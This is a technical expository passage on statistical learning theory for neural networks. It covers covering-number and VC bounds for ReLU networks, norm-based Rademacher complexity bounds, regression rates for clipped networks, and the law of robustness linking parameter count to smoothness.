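At $r=1$ the first figure falls from about 240 to 20, and depth enters only through $\log L$. So limiting individual weights is a poor way to control a wide network. Guaranteeing an operator norm of at most 1 this way would require limiting every weight to $1/m$.

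### Swapping neurons

A network computes the same function if we swap two neurons in a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of width $m$ has $m!$ such orderings. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, uses this symmetry to divide a bound on the covering number by the factorials of the layer widths. (This is Guohao Shen, not the Zuowei Shen who works on approximation by ReLU networks.)

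In the running example this divides the covering number by at most $(1{,}024!)^{24}$, which has about 63,000 decimal digits, while the number of grid points has about 1.9 billion. Bounds on the gap depend on the logarithm of the covering number, and the symmetry lowers that logarithm by at most about one part in 30,000, or less than a hundredth of a bit per weight.

In general, the symmetry removes about $mL\log m$ from a leading term of $m^2L^2\log m$, a fraction of order $1/(mL)$. If the operator norms are near 1, the entropy bound is smaller and the fraction rises to order $1/m$, still about one part in 3,000 here. Shen also links the shrinking volume of distinct parameter settings to the ease of training wide networks, but that is a separate claim about optimisation.

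The rescaling symmetry from the opening of this section also applies to a single ReLU unit. It makes at most one parameter per hidden unit redundant, again a fraction of about $1/m$. For networks of width and depth at least 60, no symmetry can change the order of the entropy, because the lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei is based on the number of distinct functions rather than the number of weight settings.

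### Very large outputs in the lower bound

To prove the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei need many networks whose functions are far apart. They use piecewise linear functions of one variable, with fixed, equally spaced breakpoints and a free height at each breakpoint. A network of width $m$ and depth $L$ can represent such functions with about $m^2L$ breakpoints. If each height can take any of $k$ well-separated values, there are about $k^{m^2L}$ functions, and the entropy is of order $m^2L\log k$.

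With weights of at most 1, however, their construction produces functions with only tiny heights. So they use half of the layers to construct the functions and the other half to amplify the result. Each amplifying layer multiplies its input by a number proportional to the width, by copying the input many times and adding up the copies.

At width and depth 60, for example, there are nine breakpoints, and the heights before amplification are below $10^{-9}$, so a single function would cover them all at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Thirty further layers each multiply the output by 30, for a total factor of $2\times10^{44}$, and the heights can then reach at least $6\times10^{29}$. Only this amplification makes the number of possible heights so large, so the term $L\log((m+1)B)$ in the lower bound comes entirely from functions with enormous outputs.

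The constants in the lower bound are also very small. For the same network, which has about 220,000 parameters, the functions in the proof account for about 800 bits of entropy. The final formula guarantees less than one bit, while the upper bound is 2.3 billion bits. The theorem establishes how entropy grows with width, depth and weight size, but its bounds are too far apart to give a good estimate for a particular network.

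### Clipping the outputs

A loss between 0 and 1 is nearly the same for an output of $10^{29}$ as for one of $10^{30}$. In regression, statisticians usually clip the outputs, replacing values above 1 by 1 and values below $-1$ by $-1$. Clipping removes most of the differences between the functions in the lower bound.

For clipped outputs, Ou and Bölcskei prove only an upper bound. It allows unrestricted weights and measures root-mean-square distance under any distribution of inputs:

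$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le C\,m^2L^2\log(mL)\,\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

This bound follows from the VC bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a theorem by Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin, which replaces Haussler's packing bound when the functions are real-valued. It does not depend on the size of the weights, and the logarithm of the resolution multiplies the other terms instead of being added to them. Without a matching lower bound, it is an open question whether the factor $L\log m$ per weight remains after clipping.

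We can show that it does by combining two other results. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, construct networks with weights of at most 1 that approximate every function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1 to within

$$\eta=\frac{C}{m^2L^2\log m},$$

provided the width and depth are large enough. We can now reuse the spikes from the lower bound on the VC dimension, this time with a height of $4\eta$ on $K=1/(8\eta)$ equal pieces of the interval. Over the middle half of each piece, the spike is at least $2\eta$ from zero, so the network's output is at least $\eta$ from zero and has the right sign. A few amplifying layers multiply the output by $1/\eta$, and clipping then makes it exactly $1$ or $-1$ there.

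The clipped networks can therefore produce every pattern of $K$ signs. A standard result from coding theory gives a set of at least $e^{K/8}$ patterns in which any two differ on at least a quarter of the pieces. The corresponding networks differ by at least $1/4$ on average over the interval, so no function lies within 0.1 of two of them. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the clipped class therefore has entropy at least $K/8$, which is of order $m^2L^2\log m$, so the leading term is needed even when every output lies between $-1$ and 1 and no weight exceeds 1.

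The upper bound for clipped outputs does not contain $B$, so at a fixed resolution the entropy stops growing once $B$ exceeds some power of $mL$. If the depth is at most a fixed power of the width, the entropy is of order $m^2L^2\log m$ for every $B\ge1$. If the depth is much larger, $\log(mL)$ and $\log m$ can differ in order, and nobody knows whether large weights then add capacity. The bounds on the VC dimension leave the same gap. It is also unknown whether $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ has to multiply the other factors when the weights are unrestricted.

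This argument works only with an average distance between functions. Nagler points out that if we use the largest difference instead, the entropy with unlimited weights is infinite even after clipping. Suppose a ramp rises from 0 to 1 within a very short interval, and we shift it by slightly more than the length of that interval. The original and shifted ramps differ by 1 at some input but agree on all but a tiny part of the domain. With large enough weights, a network can make any number of such ramps.

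The unclipped theorem can therefore be a misleading guide to useful capacity. In the formula, halving the width of a deep network leaves the leading term unchanged if we raise the weight limit from $B$ to about $2m^3B^4$. The larger weights would restore the lost entropy by allowing larger outputs, but clipping would remove most of that gain.

### Estimating a Lipschitz function

Ou and Bölcskei apply their bound to a standard problem in statistics. We observe $n$ noisy values of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and values between $-1$ and 1. We then choose the network from some class of clipped networks that has the smallest squared error on the sample. Let $\eta$ now be the error of the best approximation to the unknown function in the class. The expected squared error on new inputs is at most a constant times

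$$\eta^2+\frac{\log N(\eta^2)+1}{n}.$$

Enlarging the class reduces the first term but increases the second. No method can achieve a rate better than $n^{-2/3}$ over all such functions. This follows from a general result by Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron, which sets $\eta^2$ equal to the entropy of the unknown functions divided by $n$. Functions with Lipschitz constant 1 have an entropy of order $1/\eta$, so $\eta^2$ is of order $n^{-2/3}$.

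The best earlier result for very deep networks, by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer, gave a rate of $n^{-2/3}\log^6n$ in this case. Their theorem also covers smoother functions with several inputs. Their networks have fixed width and approximate a Lipschitz function to within order $1/L^2$, but this requires arbitrarily large weights, so they had to control the class through its VC dimension.

Ou and Bölcskei use networks of the same shape with weights of at most 1, so they can use the metric entropy instead. With a depth of order $n^{1/6}$, the approximation error is of order $n^{-1/3}$. At fixed width, the entropy at resolution $\eta^2$ is of order

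$$L\,(L+\log n),$$

which is of order $n^{1/3}$ because $L$ grows faster than $\log n$. Both terms of the error bound are then of order $n^{-2/3}$. The logarithm of the sample size is still there, but as an added term it does not affect the rate. If it multiplied $L^2$, as it does in the usual argument from the VC dimension, it would remain.

A wide network of fixed depth achieves the same rate for a different reason. Its entropy is of order $m^2\log n$, and we choose the width $m$ so that this equals $n^{1/3}$. The width is then a power of $n$ up to logarithms, so $\log m$ and $\log n$ are of the same order. The approximation error is of order $1/(m^2\log m)$, which is again of order $n^{-1/3}$. Here the capacity does contain a logarithm, but it does not appear in the rate because the approximation error is smaller by a logarithmic factor of the same order.

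As with chaining, the constants are large. The proof requires a width of at least 61 and a depth of at least $122\,n^{1/6}$, which is 1,220 layers for a million observations of a function of one variable. With the constant of 30 from the upper bound, the entropy divided by $n$ is about a million, although the squared error cannot exceed 4. The new theorem therefore gives the right rate but no useful guarantee for a data set of this kind.

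### Smoother functions and other activations

Nagler proved in 2026 that clipped ReLU networks achieve the best possible rate for functions of any smoothness $s>0$ with $d$ inputs, again with weights of at most 1. The expected squared error is of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

with no logarithm, when $m^2L^2\log m$ is of order $n^{d/(2s+d)}$. Smoothness $s$ means roughly that the function has $s$ derivatives, and $s=1$ gives the Lipschitz case. Any combination of width and depth that satisfies the condition works.

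To approximate a smoother function, the network uses a polynomial on each cell of a fine grid and has to store the coefficients. It can store only a constant number of digits per coefficient, but writing each one separately at the required accuracy takes a number of digits that grows with the logarithm of the grid size. Earlier constructions therefore lost a logarithmic factor.

Nagler's networks store differences between neighbouring coefficients. For example, the values of $x^2$ at the points $0, 0.001, 0.002, \ldots, 1$ are 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on up to a million, measured in millionths. At an accuracy of one millionth, a single value can therefore need 20 binary digits. The differences between neighbouring values are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the differences of these differences are always 2. The network can store these small second differences and add them up twice to recover the values.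 For a smoother function, it uses higher-order differences.

Ou and colleagues introduced a way to extract digits with small weights. They write the stored numbers in base 3 but use only the digits 0 and 1. This leaves a gap between numbers that begin with 0 and numbers that begin with 1, so a ramp of slope 6 can separate them however many digits follow. In base 2, the ramps get steeper with every digit, which is why the weights in the construction by Shen, Yang and Zhang grow exponentially with depth. With such weights, the $L\log B$ in the entropy formula becomes a term of order $L^2$, which worsens the regression rate.

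A logarithmic factor is unavoidable in some problems of this kind. Nagler reports one such case, from work with Langer, in which the inputs lie on a set of lower dimension than the surrounding space and the approximation must work equally well for all sets of a given Minkowski dimension.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, compare the known rates and ask whether larger weights can replace width. (They credit Liu and coauthors with an earlier ReLU estimator, based on splines, that reached the rate without a logarithm in 2022.) For ReLU networks of depth 29, the answer is no. If the target has smoothness $\beta\le1$ and $d$ inputs, the best root-mean-square error is of order

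$$(m^2\log m)^{-\beta/d}$$

even with unlimited weights.

Li and colleagues then replace the ReLU with an activation that is a triangular wave for positive inputs and an exponential curve for negative ones. At a fixed depth of 19, the best error for the same targets is of order

$$\big[m^2\log(emB)\big]^{-\beta/d}.$$

The $\log B$ factor is necessary here, since the matching lower bound also contains it. A network of width $2d+3$ can reach any accuracy if its weights are large enough. It also achieves the best regression rate without a logarithm when $\log B$ grows in proportion to $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$. Larger weights make the triangular wave oscillate faster, as with the single sine wave, whereas a ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of linear pieces however large its weights are.

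## Networks with bounded norms

The bounds so far for threshold and ReLU networks all grow with the number of weights. If we limit the norm of each weight matrix instead of the size of each weight, this dependence can disappear, and one bound then holds for networks of any width. With other norms, the bound still depends on the logarithm of the width or on a power of it.

### Small weights in place of few weights

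The simplest case is a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length at most $M$ and every input has length at most 1. To correlate best with random signs, $w$ has to point in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so the Rademacher complexity is

$$R=\frac Mn\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac{M}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last step holds because the products of different terms average to zero, so the average squared length is at most $n$. The bound on $R$ does not depend on the number of input coordinates. With $M=10$ and a million examples, $R$ is at most 0.01 in any dimension.

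Limiting the norm, like limiting individual weights, does not change the VC dimension, so norm-based bounds use margins instead. The margin of an example is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero or, with several classes, how far the correct class's output exceeds the highest of the others. The true error is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus $2R/\gamma$, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ that depends on the failure probability. Multiplying $w$ by ten also multiplies the margins by ten, so it does not improve the bound.

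Peter Bartlett extended this idea to neural networks in work published in 1996 and 1998. According to *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), his analysis in effect limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit.

### Removing one layer at a time

A matrix stretches space by different factors in different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the operator norm $\|W\|$ is the largest of them. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is also the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Let $\Pi_F$ be the product of the Frobenius norms of all layers. For ReLU networks without offsets and inputs of length at most 1, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved

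$$R\le\frac{2^{L-1}\,\Pi_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof removes the layers one at a time, starting at the output. As in the linear case, the best final layer points in the direction of a random sum, here of the last hidden layer's outputs. The squared length of that sum is $\sum_j\|w_j\|^2c_j^2$, where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$ and $c_j$ is the unit's correlation with the random signs when $w_j$ is rescaled to length 1. If $\sum_j\|w_j\|^2$ is fixed, the squared length is largest when the unit with the largest $c_j^2$ gets the whole total, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of units in the layer. Removing the ReLU multiplies the bound by 2, because $c_j$ can have either sign, and repeating the step for every layer gives a factor of $2^{L-1}$.

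Since we can rescale ReLU layers against each other without changing the function, limiting $\Pi_F$ amounts to limiting the sum of all squared weights, which weight decay penalises during training.

Limiting the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, but not the norm of the layer as a whole, does not remove the dependence on width. We can make 1,024 copies of a unit and add a layer that averages them, with a weight of $1/1{,}024$ on each copy. Each copy's weight vector is as long as the original's, and the averaging unit's weight vector has length $1/32$, so the product of the norms falls by a factor of 32 while the function stays the same. By repeating this, Neyshabur and colleagues show that such networks can shatter any number of points with a fixed margin and an arbitrarily small product of norms. Copying does not reduce the product of Frobenius norms, because 1,024 copies have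 32 times the norm of one, which cancels the factor of $1/32$.

### The supremum inside a logarithm

In the running example, $2^{L-1}$ is about 8.4 million. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, replaced this factor with one of order $\sqrt L$ by a change in the order of the steps. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$nR\le\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\,\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(x_i)\Big).$$

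We can now remove the layers inside the exponential. Each one still costs a factor of 2, but all these factors end up inside the logarithm:

$$nR\le\frac1\lambda\log\Big(2^L\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}\Big),\qquad Z=\Pi_F\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|.$$

The factor $2^L$ contributes $L\log2/\lambda$. The mean of $Z$ is at most $\Pi_F\sqrt n$, and flipping one sign changes $Z$ by at most $2\Pi_F$, so its fluctuations contribute at most $\lambda\Pi_F^2n/2$. The best choice of $\lambda$ balances this term against $L\log2/\lambda$ and gives

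$$R\le\frac{\Pi_F\,\big(\sqrt{2L\log2}+1\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 24 layers, the factor in brackets is 6.8. The bound also has no logarithm of the width, because the proof doesn't require listing the units or the weights.

Golowich and colleagues also treat networks in which the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most 1. If every input coordinate lies between $-1$ and 1, their bound is $2\sqrt{L+1+\log d}/\sqrt n$. The $\log d$ term comes from a union bound over the $d$ input coordinates, which is needed because a unit's entire weight can be on whichever coordinate best fits the signs.

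### A factor hidden in the Frobenius norms

The 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix does not stretch any vector, but its Frobenius norm is 32. If every layer of the running example is the identity, $\Pi_F$ is $32^{24}$, or about $10^{36}$. Yet this network computes only a single layer of ReLUs, since applying a ReLU twice is the same as applying it once. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) state more generally, in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, that if every layer has $r$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the bound requires on the order of $r^L$ examples.

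Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky avoid this by using the product of operator norms, with a correction for each layer. Fix a reference matrix for each layer before seeing the data, such as zero, the identity or the starting weights of training. Let $s_i$ be the operator norm of layer $i$, and let $a_i$ be the sum, over its units, of the distance between the unit's incoming weight vector and the corresponding row of the reference matrix. For inputs of length at most 1, the complexity term in their bound on the true error is at most

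$$\frac{72\,\log(2m)\log n}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\;\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L(a_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The logarithm of the width comes from the lemma that covers a single weight matrix. Take a matrix with reference zero, and write it as a weighted average of very simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry, positive or negative. Now draw $k$ of these at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them. The result equals the original matrix on average, and its squared error on the sample falls like $1/k$. To get within a root-mean-square distance $\varepsilon$ of the layer's output, $k=a^2/\varepsilon^2$ draws are enough, where $a$ is the limit on the sum of row lengths. There are $2m^2$ simple matrices to choose from, so a list of $k$ draws can take at most $(2m^2)^k$ values, and

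$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le\lceil a^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil\,\log(2m^2).$$

In the running example, $2m^2=2^{21}$, so each draw takes 21 bits to record the position and sign of an entry. In the bounds of the previous sections, the bits recorded the digits of a weight. With $a=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, 100 draws, or 2,100 bits, describe a matrix of a million weights well enough.

The $\log n$ comes from chaining, which has to stop at a finite resolution when the entropy grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

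The next table compares the three bounds for a million examples, a margin of 1 and reference matrices of zero. The last row leaves out the factor $72\log(2m)\log n$, which is about 7,600 here. The width contributes only the factor $\log(2m)$, which is about 7.6.

| Complexity term | One nonzero weight per layer, equal to 1 | Every layer the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms with $2^{L-1}$ | 8,400 | $10^{40}$ |
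| Frobenius norms with $\sqrt L$ | 0.007 | $10^{34}$ |
| Operator norms with correction | 0.12 | 120 |

If we choose the identity as the reference matrix, the last entry drops from 120 to 0. But if the reference matrices are zero, $a_i/s_i$ is at least 1, so the correction is at least $L^{3/2}$. Golowich and colleagues point out that the bound then becomes trivial at a depth of about $n^{1/3}$, even if we ignore constants and logarithms. For a million examples, that is about 100 layers.

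Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove a lower bound that contains only the product of the operator norms. This leaves open whether the correction and the logarithm of the width are necessary for their class.

### A bound with no width or depth

Golowich and colleagues give a simple reason why depth should not always matter. If a ReLU network is only one unit wide after the input, the positive factors in its later layers multiply to a single number, so the network computes $M\max(0,w\cdot x)$ for some vector $w$ of length 1 (or zero, if a factor is negative). This class is the same at every depth, and its complexity is of order $M/\sqrt n$.

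The idea extends to wide networks. The ratio $\|W\|_F/\|W\|$ of the Frobenius norm to the operator norm is at least 1 for any nonzero matrix and equals 1 only if the matrix has rank one, meaning a single nonzero singular value. Let $\Pi_F$ be an upper limit on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and $\Gamma$ a lower limit on the product of their operator norms. The product of the ratios over all layers is then at most $\Pi_F/\Gamma$. If this is 10, for example, at least one of 24 layers has a ratio of at most $10^{1/24}\approx1.10$. Replacing that layer's matrix with a rank-one matrix changes the network's output only a little. The new layer passes on a single number, so the deep network is close to a shallower one followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, which adds little complexity.

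For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, this gives

$$R\le C\,\Pi_F\,\min\left\{\frac{(\log n)^{3/4}\sqrt{\log(\Pi_F/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\;\sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\},$$

where logarithms below 1 count as 1. The left-hand expression contains neither width nor depth, but it falls only like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual rate. For a million examples, the left-hand expression is smaller only if the network has more than about 51,000 layers.

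Their lower bound for this class is of order $\Pi_F/\sqrt n$, so any upper bound must depend on the product of the norms. Nobody has shown that the factor $\sqrt L$ is also necessary for this class, and for networks one unit wide the upper bound holds without it.

### The operator norm alone

Could the operator norms be enough without a correction? Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that for ReLU networks they are not. Take one hidden layer with operator norm at most $B$ and output weights of length at most $b$. If the input dimension is large enough, such networks can shatter

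$$c\,\frac{b^2B^2m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

points with margin $\varepsilon$, for a constant $c$. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the width itself. An earlier lower bound by Golowich and colleagues also contained the width, but it required networks with several outputs.

The construction relies on the kink in the ReLU. A $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix whose entries are $1/32$ with random signs typically has an operator norm of about 2, because the signs largely cancel. Replacing every entry by its absolute value removes the cancellation and raises the norm to 32. Two ReLUs together compute an absolute value, so a network can turn a hidden layer with a small operator norm into large outputs.

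The operator norm does suffice when the activation is smooth enough. Vardi and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't depend on the width for activations whose Taylor coefficients shrink quickly. One of their examples is a rounded ReLU with a parameter $r$ that controls how sharply it bends. For $B=b=1$, their bound on $R\sqrt n$ is 2.0 at $r=1$ but $2\times10^{11}$ at $r=5$. The lower bound implies that their bound must grow without limit as the activation approaches the ReLU, and it does.

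They also show that limiting the Frobenius norm works for one hidden layer with any Lipschitz activation that is zero at zero, although this bound includes a factor of $\log^3 n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For inputs of a fixed dimension $d$, the upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed do not match in general. If the network is wide enough, they are of order $(bB/\varepsilon)^2$ and $\sqrt d\,bB/\varepsilon$ respectively, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ now limits the Frobenius norm.

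### Logarithms that no proof can remove

In one kind of network, a logarithm of the width is unavoidable. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to many patches of the input, and max-pooling then outputs the largest result. If the filter is applied to $m$ patches, the hidden layer has width $m$. For a filter layer with operator norm at most $B$ and patches of length at most 1, Vardi and colleagues bound the number of examples by a constant times $(B/\varepsilon)^2\log^2n\,\log(mn)$. They also construct a network that shatters

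$$\frac14\Big(\frac B\varepsilon\Big)^2\log m$$

points with margin $\varepsilon$.

A small case shows where the logarithm comes from. Take 3 by 3 pictures and a 2 by 2 filter, which gives four patches. Picture A has a single 1 in row 3, column 2, and picture B has a single 1 in row 2, column 3. The filter also has a single 1. If that 1 is in row 2, column 1, sliding the filter over the four patches lines it up with row 2 or 3 and column 1 or 2 of the picture, so the network outputs 1 for picture A and 0 for picture B. Each of the four positions in the filter gives a different one of the four labellings of the two pictures.

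With $k$ dimensions instead of two, there are $2^k$ patches and $2^k$ positions, and the network shatters $k$ points. At $m=1{,}024$, the position of a single weight of size 1 therefore determines the labels of ten points. The matrix covering lemma counts positions in the same way, but its logarithm appears only in an upper bound.

The logarithm of the input dimension also persists when we limit sums of absolute weights. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, study regression when the true function is itself a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers. The absolute weights entering each unit of the first layer add up to at most 1, and those in all later layers together add up to at most $v$. They prove that for every learning method there is a network in the class for which the expected squared error is at least

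$$c\,\Big(\frac vL\Big)^L\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},$$

where $c$ depends on the noise. This is a lower bound on the error of any method, so it goes further than a lower bound on the uniform gap. The upper bound they compare it with contains $\sqrt{\log p}\,\log n$ in place of $\sqrt{\log d}$. Even apart from the $\log n$, the two agree only if the number of parameters is at most a fixed power of the input dimension.

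### Distance from the starting weights

Training usually begins with random weights and may move them only a short way, so a natural constraint is a limit on the distance $\|W-W_0\|_F$ from the starting matrix $W_0$. For a linear function with a single output, limiting this distance instead of $\|W\|_F$ does not worsen the uniform convergence bound, since it only moves the centre of the ball of allowed weights.

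With several outputs, the starting point $W_0$ matters a great deal. Magen and Shamir, in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, consider functions $x\mapsto f(Wx)$, where $f$ is a fixed Lipschitz function of the whole vector $Wx$. If $W_0=0$ and the Frobenius distance from $W$ to $W_0$ is at most $B$, the number of examples required for accuracy $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the dimensions of $W$, but it is exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms in the exponent. This is because at most $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ singular values of $W$ can exceed $\varepsilon$. We can drop the others and treat $f$ as a Lipschitz function of about $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ variables, and the entropy of such functions is exponential in the number of variables. A matching lower bound shows that the exponential dependence is unavoidable.

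If $W_0$ is not zero, no bound independent of the size exists, even when the operator norm of $W_0$ is very small. Magen and Shamir use this to construct a convex learning problem that stochastic gradient descent solves although uniform convergence fails. Their lower bounds use functions $f$ that mix the coordinates of $Wx$ in complicated ways. An ordinary network with one hidden layer applies the activation to each coordinate separately. For such networks with smooth activations, they prove a size-independent bound for any $W_0$ of bounded operator norm.

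Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, cover all Lipschitz activations, including the ReLU, at the cost of a logarithm of the width. They multiply the distance each hidden unit has moved by the size of its output weight and add up the products. Let $\kappa$ be the largest such sum in the class. For one output, inputs of length at most 1 and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, the complexity is at most

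$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}\big(2+\sqrt5+c_m\sqrt\lambda\big)$$

plus a term for the hidden layer's outputs before training. Here $\lambda$ is the average squared component of the inputs along their most common direction, and $c_m$ grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$. Earlier bounds of this type for the ReLU grew like $\sqrt m$.

At width 1,024, $c_m$ is about 9.2. If the inputs are spread evenly over 1,024 directions, $\sqrt\lambda$ is $1/32$, and the logarithmic term adds only 7% to the 4.24 before it. Lei and Xie report a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant, but for inputs this spread out, a lower bound could match without containing the logarithm.

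### Layers of low rank

Trained weight matrices in deep networks often have only a few large singular values. Ledent and colleagues use this to combine norm bounds with parameter counting. They bound the sum of the $q$-th powers of each layer's singular values, where $q$ lies between 0 and 2. As $q$ approaches 0, this sum approaches the rank of the matrix, and at $q=2$ it is the squared Frobenius norm.

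In their bound on the number of examples, the product of the operator norms has the exponent $2q/(q+2)$. This is 1 at $q=2$ and 0 at $q=0$. With a smaller $q$, large norms do less damage, but the rank counts for more. At $q=0$ the norms drop out and, for layers of rank $r$, the number of examples is of order

$$m\,r\,L^2,$$

up to logarithms. For layers of rank 10 in the running example, this is 5.9 million. The parameter count times the depth, which is the order of the VC dimension without its logarithm, is about 600 million. So low rank reduces the requirement about a hundredfold, but 5.9 million is still more than the million training examples.

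### Depth or rescaling

Depth has appeared in these bounds both as an explicit factor, such as $2^{L-1}$ or $\sqrt L$, and inside products of norms. Golowich and colleagues showed that the factor $2^{L-1}$ was an artefact by removing it. The product of norms is necessary for ReLU networks of unlimited width, because Neyshabur and colleagues show that the number of points such a class can shatter with a margin of 1 grows at least in proportion to $\Pi_F$, up to logarithms. Capacity is therefore exponential in the depth if every layer may have a Frobenius norm of 2, whereas the upper bound grows only like $\sqrt L$ if the limit is 1.

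Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, separate the effect of repeated nonlinearity from that of repeated rescaling. Their classes start with linear functions of bounded size. Each further layer applies the activation and forms weighted sums in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1, with no limit on the width. For activations other than the ReLU, they divide the output by the scale of the input, so that increasing this scale does not by itself produce steeper functions. Each layer can therefore recombine its inputs but cannot amplify them. For the ReLU, the bound of Golowich and colleagues for absolute weights applies directly and grows with depth as $\sqrt L$. In the running example, the bound is 0.011.

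For ReLU networks with a single real input, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that capacity stops growing with depth, because the functions of a network of any depth lie within a fixed multiple of the class with one hidden layer. For example, a deep network can build a zigzag between 0 and 1 with 1,024 pieces by applying a tent function ten times. The slope alternates between 1,024 and $-1{,}024$, so the absolute changes in slope total about 2.1 million. With one hidden layer and inner weights of at most 1, this total can be at most 1. The one-hidden-layer class therefore contains the zigzag only if its height is scaled down from 1 to below about 1/2,100,000, and more layers can raise this height by at most a constant factor.

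Amplification also accounts for the factor $L$ in the VC dimension of ReLU networks. The networks that extract labels from the digits of a weight amplify the remaining digits after each block. If no layer can amplify its input, the outputs become too small to reach a fixed margin, although their signs may still be correct.

For networks with bounded norms, then, the large increase in the number of examples needed comes from layers that rescale their input, and depth adds little by itself. Magen and Shamir reach a similar conclusion for deep networks with many inputs. Their bound contains only the first layer's Frobenius norm and the product of the later layers' operator norms, because the later layers together form a single Lipschitz function. But the number of examples it requires is exponential in the squared norms. At the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, the factor $\sqrt L$ remains, with no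 matching lower bound. For activations other than the ReLU, the constant that relates deep to shallow classes may still grow with depth, even with a single input.

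## Networks that fit noisy labels smoothly

Random inputs in high dimensions lie far apart, so a smooth function can usually fit any labels we give them. A network with few parameters may have to change its output sharply between inputs to fit the same labels. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that this trade-off between parameter count and smoothness holds for nearly every class of functions. Their bound contains the familiar product of a parameter count and a logarithm.

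Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. It is 1 for labels of $\pm1$ chosen by coin flips. A network fits below the noise level if its mean squared error on the sample is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, which means that it has fitted part of the noise. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, and $n$ and $d$ large enough compared with $1/\varepsilon$, every function in the class that does this has, with high probability,

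$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\log(1+60DJ/\varepsilon)}},$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the parameter set. (The exact version adds a small term for the failure probability.) A classifier with a small $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ resists small deliberate changes to its input, so Bubeck and Sellke call this a law of robustness.

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, a network needs about $nd$ parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, although $n$ are enough if the fit need not be smooth. With a million examples in 1,024 dimensions, $nd$ is about a billion, which is 41 times the parameter count of the running example.

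### From one function to a class

The proof begins with a single function $f$, fixed in advance, with Lipschitz constant $K$. On a high-dimensional sphere such a function stays close to its average almost everywhere:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2aK^2}\Big),$$

where $a$ is a constant. Bubeck and Sellke call this property isoperimetry. With $K=1$, $a=1$ and $d=1{,}024$, the probability of a deviation of 1 is below $2e^{-512}$.

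Suppose the labels are random signs and $f$ must match them exactly. The average of $f$ differs by at least 1 from at least one of the labels $1$ and $-1$, so $f$ outputs that label extremely rarely. About half of the examples have that label. Therefore, if $K$ is well below $\sqrt d$, the probability that $f$ fits all the examples is at most about $\exp(-nd/(4aK^2))$. For an approximate fit, Bubeck and Sellke show that the average product of $f$ and the label noise must be at least $\varepsilon/4$, which the same concentration makes unlikely.

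By the union bound, the probability that at least one of $N$ functions fits is at most $N\exp(-nd/(4aK^2))$, which is tiny unless $K$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$. If each of $p$ parameters could take only two values, $\log N$ would be $p\log2$, and the law would contain no further logarithm.

The logarithm comes from covering the real-valued parameters with a grid. A spacing of $\varepsilon/(8J)$ is fine enough, and the usual covering argument gives $\log N\le p\log(1+60DJ/\varepsilon)$. The sample size $n$ does not appear explicitly because the spacing is tied to $\varepsilon$ and does not shrink as $n$ grows. If only $s$ of the $p$ weights are nonzero, $s$ replaces $p$ in front of the logarithm and $p$ moves inside it, so training a large network and then pruning it does not avoid the law.

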